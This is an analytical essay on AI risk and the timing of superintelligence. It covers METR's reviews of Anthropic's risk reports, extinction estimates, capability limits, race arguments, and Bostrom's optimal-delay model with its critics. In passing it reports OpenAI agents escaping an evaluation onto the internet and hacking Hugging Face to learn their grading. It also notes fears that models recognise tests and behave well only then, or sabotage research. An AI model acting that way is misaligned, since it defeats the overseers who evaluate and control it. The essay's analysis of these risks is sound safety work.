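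Any safety margin that comes from limited capability may be shrinking fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The October review appeared 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied. At the doubled pace, capabilities would advance as much in that time as they previously did in about six months. A review that relies on limited capability can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

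The margin is also becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports this problem with public models, and Anthropic admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that models will take over AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk in July was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

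METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the claim and nobody had reported such automation in months of public use. Some of the best evidence that the model was safe to release therefore became available only after its release. This supports people who think society must learn about new technology by using it, but such evidence could come too late if the next model is the first one capable of a catastrophe.

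Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the reviewers too. The October review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could have vetoed or censored it, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has too many social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to doubt its criticisms, because friendly reviewers would be more likely to leave out faults than to invent them.

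In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. She wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. A pause would be much more useful if companies agreed to supply that evidence during it.

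Delaying a model's release also does not prevent harm from its use inside the company. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest model, known as Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work. Several of the eight dangers could arise inside the company, where a model may have access to computer code, research and the training of its successors. Calculating these risks at the time of release would be too late, because the model would already be in use.

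### Whether the chance of extinction can guide policy

METR judged a few models over a short period. Others have tried to estimate the chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how anyone could reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but no technology has caused human extinction before. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The remaining source is personal judgment. Some forecasters have excellent records on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those records can't show whether the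 forecasters are good at judging very rare events.

Under a common way of grading forecasts, large errors about the chance of rare disasters barely affect a forecaster's score if no disaster happens. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose one forecaster gives every rare disaster a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none happens. Their scores differ by only about 0.0001 per question. For an ordinary event that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 60% and 70% differ by 0.07, 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about disasters by a factor of 100 and still have one of the best records.

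The best-known estimates also differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams for several months. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

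| Who made the estimate | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, caused by AI advances | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused specifically by failure to control AI | 10% (median) |
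| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | more than 10% |

The two survey results show how unreliable these estimates are. Failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so a disaster caused that way cannot be more likely than the disaster overall. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high. In the tournament, the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters' after months of debate.

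Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger from AI turned out to be negligible, though they do not conclude that AI is safe. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that do not depend on a disputed guess. This approach works well for cheap measures such as better computer security. It is less helpful for deciding whether to halt an expensive project, because a government that lets the project continue for lack of a reliable risk estimate is acting as though the danger were small. Knight saw that people who must decide a single case rely on some estimate, even if they never state it.

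Researchers also have more evidence than they did in 2024. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to find out how they were being graded. Incidents like this resemble the precursors that nuclear engineers study. Researchers can measure how often agents get around restrictions and how long people take to notice, but they still cannot say how often such an escape would become a catastrophe.

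### How low the risk would have to be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. Price thought people should study both. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss a danger to everyone, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm.

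His example of the danger of ignoring a warning is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch because of the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual rate at about one in 100.

For AI, Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk to the species. That limit is far too high by his own principle. If a plane crash kills 150 people, the expected loss is 0.000015 lives per flight. A disaster that would kill eight billion people would have the same expected loss if its probability were about two in a thousand trillion, which is close to the annual limit that Kent derived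 from British rules on nuclear waste.

Price replies to two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people often have to rely on experts' rough judgments when doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that his principle would prohibit almost anything, since even the tiniest probability of an enormous enough harm would rule something out. He accepts that this could be a problem in general, but says the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

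Price's principle does not depend on those claimed probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust. It applies unless somebody can show that the risk is extremely small, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic could not do so even for models that METR itself considered low-risk. If there is a 1% chance that Anthropic's argument is seriously wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's limit.

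The same arithmetic makes the limit a poor condition for releasing a model. No company could show that a capable model met it, so requiring it would in effect permanently ban capable models, including ones that would have done great good and no harm. The principle is more useful for deciding which dangers deserve serious study and who should pay for that study.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should keep improving but that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as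 safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

Staged deployment fits METR's findings well. If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, holding capabilities at that level preserves the main reason for confidence in their safety while researchers look for a better one. Nobody would need to calculate the probability of extinction first, but people would have to agree on how to measure capability and who decides when safeguards are adequate.

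OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possibility. If p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then:

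perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words in a text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. The measure is precise and takes little computation, and good models don't soon reach the top score, as they do on exams. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same secret text and counted words in the same way.

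Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a company that wanted to stay under a limit could make its model slightly worse at predicting text without making it worse at useful work.

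Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting text, so companies could make their models more capable without breaching the limit. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage the kind of training that worried them most.

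These are good reasons to combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, but not to give up on limits. A speed limit is useful even though speed is only one cause of accidents. The harder problem is keeping to a limit when a valuable model is about to cross it. Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds in the August report, and Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it but seems harmless. Changing a rule in response to evidence can be sensible, but when the company that made the rule also decides whether to change it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had good reasons or just found the change convenient.

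### Rivals as a reason not to wait

Companies often say they cannot wait because their competitors will not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if its own models are among the best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints this defence and the criticisms that prompted it. One critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

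People make a similar argument about countries. If American companies stop, they say, Chinese ones will catch up, and the most powerful systems will belong to a government that may use them for surveillance or war. The possible loss is serious, but its likelihood depends on what a rival is doing partly in secret, as the likelihood of a German atomic bomb did during the Second World War.

A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose a leading company can release a powerful system now with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or spend some months reducing the risk to 0.5%. If it waits, there is a chance q that a less careful rival will get there first with a system that carries a 2% risk. The risk from waiting is then:

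(1 − q) × 0.5% + q × 2%

This is more than 1% if q is above one in three, so a company that expects to lose its lead may increase the danger by waiting. But if the rival's system would also carry a 1% risk, waiting never increases the danger. So the argument against waiting holds only if the rival's system would be more dangerous than the company's own. Every company can believe this about its rivals, but they cannot all be right. A government might still accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to keep a hostile state from gaining the lead, but it should say openly that it is doing so.

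Agreed limits would remove much of this disadvantage, because a company would not fall behind by stopping if its rivals had to stop too. In the example, q falls to zero and the risk to 0.5%. Altman and Brockman's proposal would achieve this only if every serious competitor joined, including those in China, and each could check that the others were complying. Checking would be harder than it was for recombinant DNA, because AI companies can train and use a model without announcing it.

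Amodei has proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. That would help American companies trust one another. But Gyges' doubts about METR's independence would matter more if a rival's decision to stop depended on METR's reports. Rivalry also makes the risk harder to calculate, since Anthropic said it had redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers.

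Delay would do some harm even if everyone kept an agreement to wait. Altman and Brockman say that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases, and some patients would die waiting for discoveries that stronger models might have made sooner. Bostrom weighs this loss against the risk in his timing model.

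## Bostrom's calculation of how long to delay superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying advanced technology loses an enormous number of lives, but that humanity should accept almost any delay that makes its survival more likely. In 2026 he calculated how long to wait before launching superintelligence and found that, under many assumptions, the best delay was a few years or none. The conclusions differ mainly because the later calculation counts only people already alive, rather than everyone who might live in the future.

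### Future people and living people

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom counted the lives of people who could one day live around other stars. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than 10^13 for each second of delay. If the people were computer simulations powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

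Bostrom concluded against haste, even though these numbers seem to support it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of these lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction.

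Bostrom noted that the answer could be different on a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of possible future people is not a loss. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), contains a detailed version of this comparison for people now alive.

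### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because going without either is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people now alive will live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

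(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This break-even probability is so high because the possible benefit is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the probability would be 33%. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the probability would be 67%.

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would be a slight improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would surely reject such a launch, so they must care about more than average life expectancy.

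### The best time to launch

In practice, developers could also launch later, after research had made the system safer. Bostrom's model of this choice has four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p is the chance that a launch at a given moment would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research reduces p.

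Suppose people consider waiting slightly longer, and measure everything as a fraction of a 1,400-year life. For each year of waiting, the risk falls by rp. People also live through that year, which is worth one year in 1,400, or m1. But a person has a chance m0 of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The gains and losses balance when:

rp + m1 = m0 × (1 − p)

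Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (r + m0)

Bostrom reaches the same result by writing out the expected years of life for a launch after t years:

expected years = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p) ÷ m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch happens when p falls to the value above. If p is already lower, people should launch at once.

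Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. The table compares this with other launch dates.

| Launch after | People who die waiting | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
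| 0 years | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 12% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 |
| 15 years | 31% | 10% | 876 |
| 30 years | 53% | 2% | 668 |

In this case, launching anywhere between five and 15 years from now gives up less than 4% of the best result. Launching immediately gives up almost a quarter of it, as does waiting about 30 years.

The next table gives the best delay for other starting risks and rates of progress, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

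| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

These figures fit the pattern Bostrom describes, in which very fast progress makes long waits unnecessary and very slow progress often makes them pointless. If launching carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once. Waiting a year would lower the risk by half a percentage point, and 2.5% of people would die in the meantime.

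Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. In a population of eight billion, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. He chose 2.5% because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years, but most people face a low death rate for decades and a high one in old age. The best time to launch depends on the death rate at that time, not on how long people would live without superintelligence.

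People now alive will be older in ten or 20 years, so their death rate will be higher. If it is 1%, then in the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be after about 17 years instead of nine, when the risk would be 8% instead of 19%.

The answer also depends heavily on age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Putting m0 = m1 into the formula gives an acceptable risk of zero, so for now that person gains from waiting as long as research is reducing the risk at all. In the same example, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch within about four months, at a risk of 48%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, including many sick and old people, would favour an earlier launch.

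### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences. A discount rate of 3% makes each year of life count for about 3% less than the year before it. This shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades, so people should be less willing to gamble their present lives. With a discount rate d, the risk at which to launch becomes:

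p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (r + m0 + d)

Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after launch is much better than life now, because impatient people don't want to wait for it. However, even an unlimited improvement in the quality of life would not always justify launching immediately. People would have to survive the launch to enjoy it, and a short wait could improve their chances of surviving.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion by assuming that each extra year adds less value to a long life than to a short one. The table shows how these changes affect the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. All but the last row use his 2.5% death rate.

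| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with Bostrom's medium risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |
| Basic model with a 1% death rate | 17.3 years | 8% |

Bostrom takes his medium level of risk aversion from studies in health economics, but it is quite mild. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. At his medium level, ignoring discounting, a person would refuse that bet but accept it if the chance of death fell below 40%. Many people would want much better odds. The studies may also be a poor guide to how people value lives of 1,400 years.

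### Pausing once the system exists

So far the model assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system they could launch, because they could test that system directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

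The basic formula shows why this favours a short pause. If the risk is falling by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 2%. The threshold is 8% if the risk is falling by 25% a year, and 32% if it is falling by 5%. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for six months and 25% for the next year. After those 18 months it would be about 8%. If progress then slowed to 5% a year, the risk would already be below the 32% threshold, so there would be no reason to wait longer.

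In Bostrom's fuller version, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. It can even make sense to hurry until the system exists, so that researchers sooner reach the stage when their work is most productive. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on the doubtful assumptions that researchers learn much more from the finished system than from earlier ones and that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe before its official launch. But companies already use unreleased models internally, as Anthropic did with Model 2. If a dangerous system could escape or sabotage research during the pause, hurrying to build it would expose people to that danger sooner.

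Bostrom also considers a case where people don't know the risk but can test for it. The risk when the system is ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. The estimate drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. Waiting has option value because this information can change the decision. Developers should therefore choose a rule for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. They can launch early if the system keeps passing, but should wait if it keeps failing.

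The tests are useful only if a dangerous system is more likely to fail them than a safe one. If a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well during it, as METR's reviewers feared, repeated passes would give developers false confidence. Bostrom adds that the tests have no value unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that his calculations do not, on their own, support any particular policy. Nobody can choose a launch date for the whole world, and he lists many ways that a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If computer chips and AI methods kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward.

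A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without such procrastination, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, because younger people would replace them as they aged.

The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to do extra safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the delays he calculates. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after it has served its purpose. An international ban would leave fewer places for unsafe work to continue, though enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control.

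These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that pausing is worse than continuing. Bostrom lists what might happen without saying how likely it is, and he gives much less space to how a pause could help. A pause with a fixed end date and stated conditions for resuming would avoid some of the problems on his list, as the short halt to recombinant DNA work did.

### Häggström's objections

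In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was alarmed that Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to extinction risk, had written a paper that mostly favoured an early launch. His main objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission, but Häggström calls this acknowledgement a "deniability clause". He thinks it would let Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone criticised them, while policymakers might still take them literally.

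The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the person-affecting assumption in the abstract and puts the words "existing people" in the paper's subtitle, so he did not hide it. But he also writes, without that qualification, that launching superintelligence is like surgery rather than Russian roulette. A reader who remembers only that comparison could easily miss how much it leaves out.

Bostrom has answered critics by saying that he regards the person-affecting view as only one possible part of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

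Even a modest concern for future people changes the answer considerably. Suppose humanity's survival is worth as much for the sake of all future generations combined as the 1,400-year lives are to people now alive, and that future generations lose nothing from a delay of a few decades. In the main example, it is then best to launch after 17 years, at a risk of 8%. If future generations count ten times as much, the best wait is about 39 years and the risk is less than 1%. Bostrom gave them vastly more weight than that in *Astronomical Waste*.

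Häggström also argues that most people don't want what Bostrom assumes they want. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. A grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, he notes, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's sake, so these wishes may roughly cancel out. That argument covers only concern for people who are already alive, and leaves out a grandparent's wish for the family to continue for centuries or anyone's wish for humanity to survive.

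Häggström's last objection concerns consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but the developers of superintelligence would be making that kind of decision for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

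A supporter of an early launch could answer that waiting also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. A cancer patient who wants to take the risk might die because healthier people voted to wait. But this doesn't justify letting a few companies decide for everyone. Volunteers for Covid-19 challenge trials could accept a risk for themselves, but a launch that might kill everyone also endangers people who haven't agreed to it. A majority vote wouldn't remove that problem, but it would show whether people value longer lives as highly as Bostrom's model assumes.

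### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

Jones starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, this multiple rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which is ten in this case.

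If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the multiple rises slowly. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if well-being has an upper limit, the multiple rises much faster. In one such case, people should use the AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the extinction risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

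In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking. In the last column, AI immediately gives people unlimited consumption but does not make them live longer.

| How quickly extra money loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% | 93% |
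| Quickly | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If each extra dollar benefits people much less than the one before, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer life justifies a large one. This helps explain why Bostrom's figures for acceptable risk are so high, since they come mainly from the assumption that superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should accept a far smaller risk.

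When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate rises from about 30% to 91%. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. The acceptable risk rises because Jones compares using the AI with never using it, which would deny longer lives to all future generations. If people could get the same benefit a few decades later at a lower risk, concern for future generations would be a reason to wait. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out this possibility.

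Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, in a post on *'The AI Dilemma'*. A correction added to the post in August 2025 explained that the code for calculating the best pause had found the best answer near its starting point instead of the best overall. The corrected code showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases where the original code had found no worthwhile pause. This is the kind of argument error that Ord and colleagues warned about, and it occurred in a calculation that someone might have used to decide whether to pause.

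### A proposal to wait until 2040

In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the nonprofit AI Futures Project recommended delaying superintelligence by about a decade. Its forecasters describe a future in which the United States and China jointly postpone it from 2030 to 2040. They call this "the least bad plan" they know of, not a prediction.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI systems were roughly as capable as the best human experts. These systems would do safety research inside guarded data centres, so the plan would not depend on trusting them completely.

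Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. International agreements often collapse, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A country that had secretly kept 1.5% of the chips might build a dangerous system, though the forecasters estimate this would take more than ten years. As chips and methods improve, smaller groups could also build such systems. Meanwhile, the danger from wars and engineered diseases would continue.

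At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, though an earlier superintelligence could not have saved all of them. In Bostrom's basic model, a ten-year delay that removed the entire risk would be worthwhile only if the initial risk was above 21%. With a 1% death rate instead of 2.5%, the threshold falls to about 9%. It would be lower still if human-level AI cured diseases during the pause, as Alexander expects. Bostrom agrees that major medical advances without superintelligence would justify a longer wait.

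The two proposals are therefore more similar than their dates suggest. Both involve pausing once very capable systems exist and using them for safety research. But Bostrom would pause with a system that was ready to launch as a superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project would stop at a level that people could probably still contain. Stopping at the lower level seems safer because a failure during the pause would be easier to survive.

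Getting the two governments to agree is harder. Axios' *First look* points to a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Such a plan could at least be ready if a crisis changed the politics, but it would be much less useful as a reason for one company or country to stop alone.

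### Inputs nobody can measure

Nobody knows two of the most important inputs to Bostrom's formula, the risk from launching today and how quickly research is reducing it. Published estimates of the chance of extinction range from below 1% to above 10%. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, an initial risk of 3% justifies a delay only if research can cut it by more than about 54% a year, and an initial risk of 10% only if research can cut it by more than about 20% a year. No one can reliably tell whether safety research is that productive. Jones faces the same difficulty and calls his yearly extinction risks "completely made up".

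A rough idea of the inputs is sometimes enough to make the formula useful, though a supporter of the incalculability position could conclude that it is useless. Suppose the initial risk is known to be 50%, but nobody knows whether it will fall by 1% or 10% a year. The table shows the expected years of life in each case, using Bostrom's death rates.

| Choice | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
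|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 | 700 |
| Wait 9.4 years | 612 | 910 |

Waiting loses 88 years if progress is slow but gains 210 if it is fast, so waiting is better if there is at least a 30% chance of fast progress. People could also reduce the loss by ending the wait early if the research was not working, but they would need a way to tell. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk from Anthropic's current models, let alone show whether the risk had fallen by 1% or 10% in a year. Better ways to measure safety would therefore be valuable even before they made any system safer.
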